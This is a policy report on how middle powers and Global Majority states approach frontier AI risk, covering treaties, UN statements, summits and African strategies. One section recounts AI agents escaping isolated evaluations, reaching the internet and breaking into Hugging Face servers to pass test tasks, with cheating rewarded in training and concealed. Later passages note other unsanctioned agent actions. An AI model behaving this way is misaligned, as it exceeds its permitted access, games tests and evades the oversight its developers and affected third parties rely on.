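# How countries outside the United States, China and the European Union judge and govern AI risk

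## What a country without a frontier AI developer has to decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data, can do many tasks, and can serve as the base for many products. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models, and the European Union has the most developed law on them. Every other government, from Kenya's to Japan's, has to decide what to do about a technology that its citizens already use but it had little part in developing.

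### Where frontier AI comes from

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. "Notable" is a broad category, because Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the underlying list, admits models for historical interest or heavy citation as well as for capability. A stricter test leaves very few developers outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) borrows a threshold from Californian law, under which a frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. On published estimates, neither Mistral AI in France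 nor Cohere in Canada meets it.

Computing power is concentrated in the same places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026).

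A model's risks spread as widely as its use, because the developer fixes most of what it can do, and many of its faults, during training, and every product that runs on it inherits both. People in Nairobi and Ohio may use the same system, but the Kenyan government has no say over how it is trained. Schwab and colleagues write that such a state must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". A licence works only where a regulator can stop the activity, and training takes place in a foreign data centre under foreign law. Most of the profit also goes to a foreign head office. The phrase slightly overstates the problem, since a government can tax sales and regulate products in its own market, but it can do so only after the model has been built.

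### Four kinds of risk

Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, is the most familiar risk. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce such images depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but offenders can make them wherever the model is available. The victim's country can prosecute the offender but cannot retrain the model.

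Loss of control can happen without a human offender. It means that people can no longer reliably correct, limit or shut down an AI system. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines it in nearly the same way. The incident that has come closest so far was in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at the American developer OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI stopped them, so the incident was more a warning than a full case of loss of control.

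Concentration of power is the risk that whoever controls frontier AI gains power over everyone else. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives an example. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later lifted the order, but the partner countries had learned that their access depended on a decision they had no part in.

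AI could disrupt a country's economy without any accident, crime or show of force. A country that earns much of its export income from call centres and back-office work for foreign firms would lose those jobs if the firms handed the work to AI, while the savings would go abroad. In a UN statement on the Panel's first report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said more generally that where institutions and skills are missing, AI can displace workers and "leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind".

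Measures against one of these risks can make another worse. When a superpower restricts a model because criminals might use it for hacking, it also decides which foreign hospitals and banks may use it for defence. States without a frontier developer disagree in large part because they differ on which of the four risks they fear most.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models for hacking skill to decide what safeguards they need. It runs the tests in isolated virtual computers, many of them with no internet access. Between May and July 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) got around this isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they turned a piece of shared internal software into a message board, reached the internet, and broke into servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI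 models and data.

The agents' actions were aimed at passing the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and credentials for its internal messaging. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The account in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* makes clear that no human directed the individual steps.

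For most of the ten weeks between the first message on the board and OpenAI's public statement, the company did not understand what was going on, and a foreign ministry had no obvious way to find out sooner. The first message dates from 12 May. An OpenAI team saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know about the board or grasp its importance. Hugging Face disclosed a security breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were responsible.

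Researchers disagree about what the incident proves. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined the ordinary remedy, company liability.

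OpenAI's account supports both readings. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that fed into the main model, and the training rewarded it, which is a problem with how developers make agents. There was also a problem with how the company managed its agents, because it ran the tests under reduced safeguards and missed an early sign. A country without a frontier developer has reason to care which problem matters more. Liability law could deal with careless management, though the company and most of its assets are under the jurisdiction of American courts. If training itself tends to produce agents that cheat and conceal it, a lawsuit would come only after the harm was done.

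In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a public testing body, also reported nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI that day, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the General Assembly, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The count measures attention to AI rather than agreement about it, and many of those speakers wanted fairer access to AI at least as much as control over it.

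### Middle powers and the Global Majority

Scholars disagree about what "AI middle power" means. Here it means a state that has no frontier developer but still has some influence over AI through its market, industry, diplomacy or law. This follows Schwab and colleagues, who define the group by its position in the AI economy. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht uses the term more narrowly, to mean most advanced economies other than the United States and China. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*, he and Dean Ball say a middle power must have significant institutional and industrial capacity, which they think distinguishes it from the least developed nations.

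International-relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is, and the choice of definition affects which countries and questions get attention. A definition based on wealth would tend to leave out Kenya and Nigeria, yet Schwab and colleagues find that both are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. People who start from wealth will mostly ask how a country can profit from AI, while those who start from its legal and diplomatic position will sooner ask what it can require.

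"Global Majority" refers to the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, where most people live. Many writers call these countries the Global South. Those who prefer the newer term like it because it refers to population rather than economic rank. But it is broad enough to group Singapore with the Democratic Republic of Congo and, read literally, it includes China, which has frontier developers of its own. India, Brazil and Kenya are Global Majority countries without a frontier AI developer. Switzerland and Canada also lack one but are not part of the Global Majority.

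The countries vary more than either label suggests. Schwab and colleagues scored the jurisdictions they studied on six measures, including economic weight, defence, computing infrastructure and democracy, and the scores ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. India, Japan and Switzerland are democracies, the United Arab Emirates has hereditary rulers, and Vietnam is a one-party state. Taiwan has TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, and no other place has anything comparable.

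A country's industrial strength can also lie in the companies based there or in the work done on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records who holds each one. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Neither a head office nor a factory gives the government control by itself. Google DeepMind, for example, works from London but belongs to an American company.

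### What such a state still controls

A state without a frontier developer still decides what it permits at home. It can ban particular uses, set conditions for banks or hospitals that rely on a model, and approve or refuse foreign data centres. In their study of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues address the harder question of how far such rules reach the developer.

A country without a frontier AI developer has to decide which AI systems to buy. A ministry can use a contract to set terms for a developer that no local statute binds. But buying also makes the country dependent on the developer, as the June cut-off showed. Worry about that dependence is behind the interest in sovereign AI, a policy of keeping some national control over the computing power, data, models or services a country relies on. Most such policies seek less independence than the term implies. The approaches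 in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a 2026 paper from the London think tank Chatham House, include specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the superpowers.

The state must then decide whom to trust to evaluate whether a model is safe enough to use. An evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The state can set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI and advises government on the risks. It can also use another country's findings or take the developer's word. The last option has become less comfortable because outsiders can check less of what developers say. By Stanford HAI's count, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

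Some states can offer or withhold something the frontier developers need. Taiwan's chip plants are the obvious example. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that leverage at a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable where AI progress is fast and the leading country has reason to shut others out. A country with little to withhold has to seek influence in other ways, for instance through diplomacy, where it can choose to back a treaty, a UN process, a bloc of like-minded states, or an appeal for limits such as the 2026 Call for Control.

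A government can also prepare for accidents without anyone's permission. It can decide who must report a serious incident, who receives the report, and who can disconnect a system at night. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes grave harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. Practical reasons alone make a strong case for working with others on this. The Panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, and it points to aviation, where incident reporting has long been routine.

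Governments have discussed these questions at AI summits in Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Another is planned for Geneva in June 2027. Neither the United States nor China has hosted a summit.

There are three competing views on how such states should use the powers they have. The first is that they should join in limits on frontier AI, because its worst accidents would also harm countries that didn't build it. The second is that they should put access and development first, because for much of the world the more immediate danger is being left without the technology or having to accept other people's terms for it. The third is that they should take frontier development as given, adapt to it faster than their rivals, bargain, and build leverage. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues the most optimistic version of this third view.

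## The case for joining in limits on frontier AI

The argument for limits starts from the harm AI could do to countries that had no part in building it. A system that escaped its developer's control could reach computers anywhere on the internet, and most of those computers are in such countries. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government database was a mild example. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, warns that faulty or compromised AI could also start or widen an armed conflict, which would harm countries outside it too.

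No state can protect itself from the risks of frontier AI alone. A government can stop an unsafe medicine at the border, but declining to buy an AI model doesn't prevent a criminal abroad from using it to attack a hospital. Better cyber defence helps, though governments often have to build it against AI abilities they have only just learned about. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

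The two leading states are unlikely to slow down unprompted, because each has reason to fear the other would pull ahead. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) attributes the failure of international AI governance to this kind of rivalry. It argues that people saw the risks early enough, but that the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, which makes coordination "close to impossible".

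Countries without a lead in AI, such as Norway and Kenya, would give up less than the United States if development slowed, and they would share in any disaster. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI argue that a middle power that can neither compete nor make the superpowers stop may have to fall back on a "Vassal's Wager". It would ally itself with one superpower and hope that nobody loses control of the technology and that its ally respects its sovereignty after winning. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), goes further in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If he is right, the superpowers are potential members of a treaty too.

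Anyone who takes loss of control seriously will find most of this hard to dispute. But slower development would also delay any benefits of the technology, and countries with few doctors or teachers may lose more from that delay than rich ones. Somebody would also have to run the limits, which is why Pakistan warned about gatekeeping. The larger problem is that a state can have a legitimate objection to a risk but no way to make the United States or China respond to it.

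### The appeals that came first

Scientists and AI company staff made this argument publicly before many national leaders took it up. In 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It left governments to choose the limits. Less than a month before the deadline, no such agreement exists.

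More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican in July 2026 and produced the Rome Declaration. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that they asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command and launch of nuclear weapons. They also wanted to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt it.

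On 29 July, soon after the Hugging Face incident became public, employees and executives of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Hsiao (2026) reported more than 1,100 signers in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, and Clarke later reported more than 1,300. The signers warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing it. Clarke calls the request vague, which is partly fair, since the signers wanted the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Their decision to address the US government suggests that they think the choice lies there.

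Even so, these appeals were useful to politicians elsewhere. A prime minister accused of alarmism for saying that AI could grow beyond human control can now respond by pointing to the people who build the systems.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland headed the list of signatories when the Call for Control appeared on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council briefing. In the launch text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders refer to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and into real-world systems, and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". They make three demands:

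1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have scientific capacity and evaluations they can trust.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

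Mandatory testing needs a law, but none of the signatories promises to pass one. The leaders propose that the new institution call a meeting when a model crosses certain thresholds, but they do not define the thresholds or ask for a power to stop the work. They also do not mention recursive self-improvement. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme AI risks. He welcomed the idea of an international institution as a first step, but wanted countries to press companies at once to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He also opposed any legal shield for the companies and asked for investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

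Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Twelve of the countries are outside the EU: Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. That is a wide range of incomes and political systems for a statement on AI safety. The passages on access probably helped attract this range of countries, since the leaders say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in how much they benefit from AI.

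The statement is still open for endorsement. The Dutch government published it on 22 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries at that time, one more than on the Finnish list. She noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, and none appears to have joined since. Brazil, South Korea and Switzerland are also missing from the launch list.

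The missing signatories matter most in the chip industry. The Netherlands signed, and it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea did not sign, so the group lacks several of the places that could most easily interrupt frontier AI development.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France launched its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it on 9 November. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signers promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate".

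The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak. The phrase "where appropriate" supports this criticism, because it seems to let a company decide when outsiders may test its models.

The two statements have different weaknesses. The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked for mandatory testing, but no frontier developer signed with them. President Macron got two of the most important developers to sign, but on terms they could probably have met without changing much. Still, a company that has publicly promised to share alerts will find it harder to defend staying silent after the next incident, which gives foreign governments more leverage than they had in July.

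### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI want middle powers to go well beyond appeals and prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. They have designed a binding agreement that would begin without either superpower.

Conjecture and ControlAI suggest borrowing the rules for checking compliance from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Under that draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council, on the ground that their participation is key to any AI agreement. Conjecture and ControlAI try to solve the earlier problem of how to get the superpowers to join.

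The proposed agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, signatories would give up little. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for such controls.

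A country that pursued AI research outside the verification system would face penalties that increased with the danger of the research. They would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the penalty for each breach in advance, which makes the response predictable, and all members would impose it together, which spreads any retaliation across the group. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

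The authors accept that this departs a long way from custom, but they justify it by a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, whereas the authors expect that whoever automates AI research will keep extending its lead until nobody can resist it. They hope the coalition would make this competition a reason to join. As the coalition grew, staying outside would become a greater disadvantage, until one superpower saw that it could badly weaken the other by joining.

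The starting threshold is harder to reach than it sounds. On a rough count, the 20 countries behind the Call for Control produce 15 per cent of world output and have 6 per cent of the world's people. India alone could close the population gap. Without India, the United States or China, the coalition would need a group like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh to join, and several of those governments may care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it.

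Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the plan is honest about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, and that this makes it impossible to win support for. He describes a strategy that requires full commitment, has no built-in way to back out, and offers "great rewards for defection". If the coalition succeeds, a country that stayed out is as safe as the members and has given up nothing. If it fails, a country that left early still has access to American models and chips, which the remaining members have lost.

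Joint escalation and trade barriers against outsiders partly address this, because members share the burden of staying loyal and lose more by leaving. These measures work less well if Washington deals with members one at a time, offering one a tariff cut and another a chip licence. One of the proposal's authors has conceded this in an online discussion, adding that the first version did not deal with it and that very heavy penalties for defectors might help. The author said the plan ultimately needs governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expects a superpower's victory to end its own independence would be hard to bribe.

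That is a fair reply, but it makes the treaty depend on a conviction that few governments have shown. None of the leaders who signed the Call for Control asked for more than tests, reports and a possible institution. The plan is also less likely to work the longer countries wait. By its own account, even complete economic isolation may not dissuade a superpower once it believes superintelligence is within reach. Britain's AI Security Institute now warns that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that this is speeding up development.

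### If the United States and China refuse

The signatories of the Call for Control could set up their institution without the superpowers. It could collect incident reports, agree on testing methods, and help governments such as Kenya's evaluate the models they buy. It could inspect an American developer's laboratory only if the company or the US government let it in.

Economic pressure is harder to apply, because many of the countries that could apply it have chosen to work within an American framework. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, suspicion of the United States is growing fast, but middle powers that have built no framework of their own still side with Washington by default. A country that withheld chip-making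 equipment could expect the US to withhold something in return, and the June order on Mythos and Fable showed how quickly Washington can act.

Leicht doubts that gentler pressure would work better. He sees no way that a US government, even a Democratic one, would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He argues that rules from abroad have worked best when officials settled them quietly and few politicians were watching. He appears to have written before the summer of 2026, since he treats the Red Lines appeal as recent and says that most powerful decision-makers on AI have not heard of it. That claim now looks dated, since dozens of national leaders raise AI at the United Nations. But if he is right about quiet rule-making, their attention makes American resistance more likely. He advises middle powers to look after their national interests first.

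Some supporters of limits make a longer-term case. Chatham House recommended in March that states and companies prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to use its aftermath to coordinate. By this reasoning, a statement that changes nothing today is still worth having because frightened governments will adopt whatever text is ready. Leicht has heard this defence of the Red Lines and is not persuaded. The outcome would depend heavily on the kind of crisis. An accident that alarmed Washington and Beijing equally might lead them to negotiate, while a cyberattack that each blamed on the other could make them race harder.

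### Britain's plan for the G20

The UK government is trying to include both superpowers in talks from the start. It takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies to which the United States and China both belong, after a summit in Miami this month. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Burnham's September announcement that he would use the post to broker a global agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker". His name is missing from the Call for Control, perhaps because a would-be broker has a reason not to sign other people's petitions.

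His tone sharpened on 30 November, after the AI Security Institute sent him a letter on the growing risks. He read part of it to the parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) gives the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Institute believes, though it "remain[s] highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside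 the companies. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami meeting, and Burnham has offered the Institute's expertise to other countries.

The offer to share testing expertise is the most solid part, because Britain can carry it out whatever the superpowers decide. But it still depends on developers cooperating voluntarily. Burnham has only "asked" companies to be transparent. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about its safety work.

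Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) encourages Britain to organise the middle powers, which increasingly see a need to cooperate. The think tank's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, December 2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. The two efforts may conflict. Middle powers can agree on stricter terms without the superpowers, whereas the G20 works by consensus, so either superpower could block a guardrail it disliked.

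Burnham wants to follow the example of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists the obstacles to his plan: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, splits within the British government and a tight timetable. His task is also harder than Brown's, because the countries Brown brought together had already suffered the crisis and wanted it to end, while the United States and China each still hope to gain from being ahead in AI.

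The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham admits the world cannot wait that long. If he acts sooner with willing countries, he may end up with much the same group that signed the Call for Control, plus Britain. The signatories would gain a partner with experience of testing frontier models, but most of the companies that build those models would still be under American or Chinese jurisdiction.

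## The case for putting access and development first

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America worry less about an AI catastrophe than about having little share in the benefits of AI. They see exclusion as the more immediate danger, because a country short of electricity, engineers and computing power falls further behind each year, whether or not an AI system ever escapes human control. Safety rules could widen the gap. Countries that already have the technology could write rules that only their own companies can afford to follow, or cite safety as a reason to withhold models and chips.

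The complaint is partly about authority. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate in September 2026, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who is accountable when it does harm (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). A government can accept every warning about frontier AI and still object that the people who design it and gain most from it live elsewhere.

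### What governments said at the United Nations

Nigeria took the hardest line. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, told the General Assembly on 24 September, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." In the statement, published by Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), Tinubu compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people and invites the world to work with young Nigerians on putting the technology to good use.

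The knife comparison fits misuse, where the outcome depends on the user's purpose, but it fits loss of control poorly because a knife, unlike OpenAI's agents, does nothing by itself. Later in the same address, Tinubu says that no nation can fully secure itself against dangers from beyond its borders, including cyberattacks. Nigerian officials are also drafting demanding requirements for AI providers, so the line about paranoia seems aimed more at fearfulness than at regulation itself.

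Pakistan wanted limits as well as access. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that people must keep control at every stage of AI design and must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). This demand goes further than the Call for Control. Dar objected to a few countries or companies setting the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. He said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping," as quoted in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

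Conjecture and ControlAI cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for controls on AI, but neither Pakistan nor India ever joined it. India has long called the treaty discriminatory because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to the other members. An AI treaty that froze the present order would meet the same complaint. Dar instead proposes an open forum under the UN in which every state takes part. His warning about decisions made in a handful of capitals is a little at odds with Pakistan's founding membership of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative.

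India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Assembly on 26 September that "we believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," including by developing its own models. Read strictly, that right would rule out any international cap on what a country may train. According to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), he also warned that misuse could worsen bias and said that technology that had promised hope had also become a source of anxiety.

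Such a right is most useful to a country with India's engineers and market. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Bangladesh asked for help. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". She backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which her country mines. Her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, spoke in almost the same terms of one divide becoming another, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

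Malaysia worried about getting the wrong kind of investment. Its foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). The centres use local water, energy and land, while most of the profit may go abroad.

These demands can conflict. India could exercise its right, build successful models and sell them to Bangladesh, which would then have cheaper AI but depend on a new foreign supplier. A government can also want both access and limits. None of these governments signed the Call for Control at its launch, but South Africa did, and its foreign minister also told the Assembly that Africa must have a stake in writing the rules.

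### Argentina's argument about liberty

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also spoke against restricting AI, but he sees the state as the threat. He said that giving governments control over AI innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Jahangir and Hendrix report that he promised not to regulate preemptively and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents.

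Pakistan and the DR Congo want a say in making international rules. Milei's objection would apply to those rules even if every country had an equal vote on them. He argues that inventors do more good when nobody has to approve their work first, and that investors will go where they face the least interference.

The offer of limited liability is the weakest part of Milei's proposal. If an AI agent empties an Argentine firm's bank account, the firm bears any loss above the cap on what the operator owes. Waiting to regulate until a harm appears is easier to defend when the injured can sue for full damages, because the threat of a lawsuit then deters some of the harm that a rule would prevent, but Milei proposed to weaken both regulation and liability. He might answer that a country far from the frontier of AI development has few other ways to attract AI companies. That argument concerns competition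 for investment and does little to establish whether the agents are safe.

### What the New Delhi summit changed

Governments that put development first had already changed the agenda of the AI summits before they spoke in New York. In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series to be held in the Global South. The earlier summits had emphasized frontier risks, safety guardrails and voluntary commitments (The Week, 2026), and India widened the agenda to include what AI could do for growth, social inclusion and sustainability.

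The change is plain in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). Its seven themes include skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. Under another theme, "secure and trusted AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, and policies that leave room for innovation. The text does not use the word "risk" or mention loss of control or testing models before release.

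The declaration committed its endorsers to almost nothing. They "take note" of a charter on spreading AI more widely, which they call voluntary and non-binding, and of a voluntary collection of successful uses that other countries could copy. The science network, the security resources and the principles on retraining workers are voluntary too. The declaration sets no deadline, commits no money and creates no body to check progress. The summit also produced two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes as voluntary. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

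These light terms attracted a wide group. The official list has 89 names, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. But Nigeria, Pakistan, the DR Congo and Argentina are missing from the official list, which has only twelve African states.

The declaration did poorly on access, the summit's main subject. Four months after endorsing it, the US government ordered the cut-off of Mythos and Fable, and nothing in the declaration gave India or any other endorser grounds to object. The summit showed that developing countries could change a meeting's agenda, which has some value, but no one promised to keep supplying them with AI.

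### Development and safety in African policy

"Our slumber worries me more than AI," Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) uses his remark to introduce a study of how African governments rank opportunity and risk. It divides the risks into proximate and structural. Proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, come from systems already in use. Structural risks, such as concentrated power, weaker democratic oversight and systems that pursue goals harmful to people, may grow as AI becomes more capable.

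They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, along with strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. The sample was too small and varied for automated text analysis, so they read each document in full and graded it. For strategies, they recorded the overall tone, the emphasis on development, the prominence of safety, and how specific the document was about institutions and enforcement. They sorted the speakers into "development champions", "governance advocates" and "strategic balancers".

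All thirteen national strategies, and the African Union's, scored high for development. On safety the thirteen split almost evenly, with six low, one medium, and six medium-high or high. Nine countries appear in both sets of documents, so their strategies can be compared with what their leaders said in public:

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
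| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

Four of the nine countries give safety more prominence in their strategies than in their speeches, and only South Africa does the reverse. Nigeria's strategy contains a formal framework for assessing risk, so the speech in New York is a poor guide to what its officials have written. The discussion of safety is overwhelmingly about proximate risks, and Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of structural risks in either the strategies or the speeches.

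The researchers based the grades on their own reading, and they warn that strategies often promise more than a government can carry out. They studied only the most active countries because most African states have no AI strategy, and they suspect that the continent as a whole is doing worse than the grades suggest.

One defence of these governments is that AI safety is a luxury, which a country can turn to after it has met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present, so a government that waits is putting off current problems. They also call the trade-off between safety and opportunity "largely artificial" and partly a product of politics, because large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

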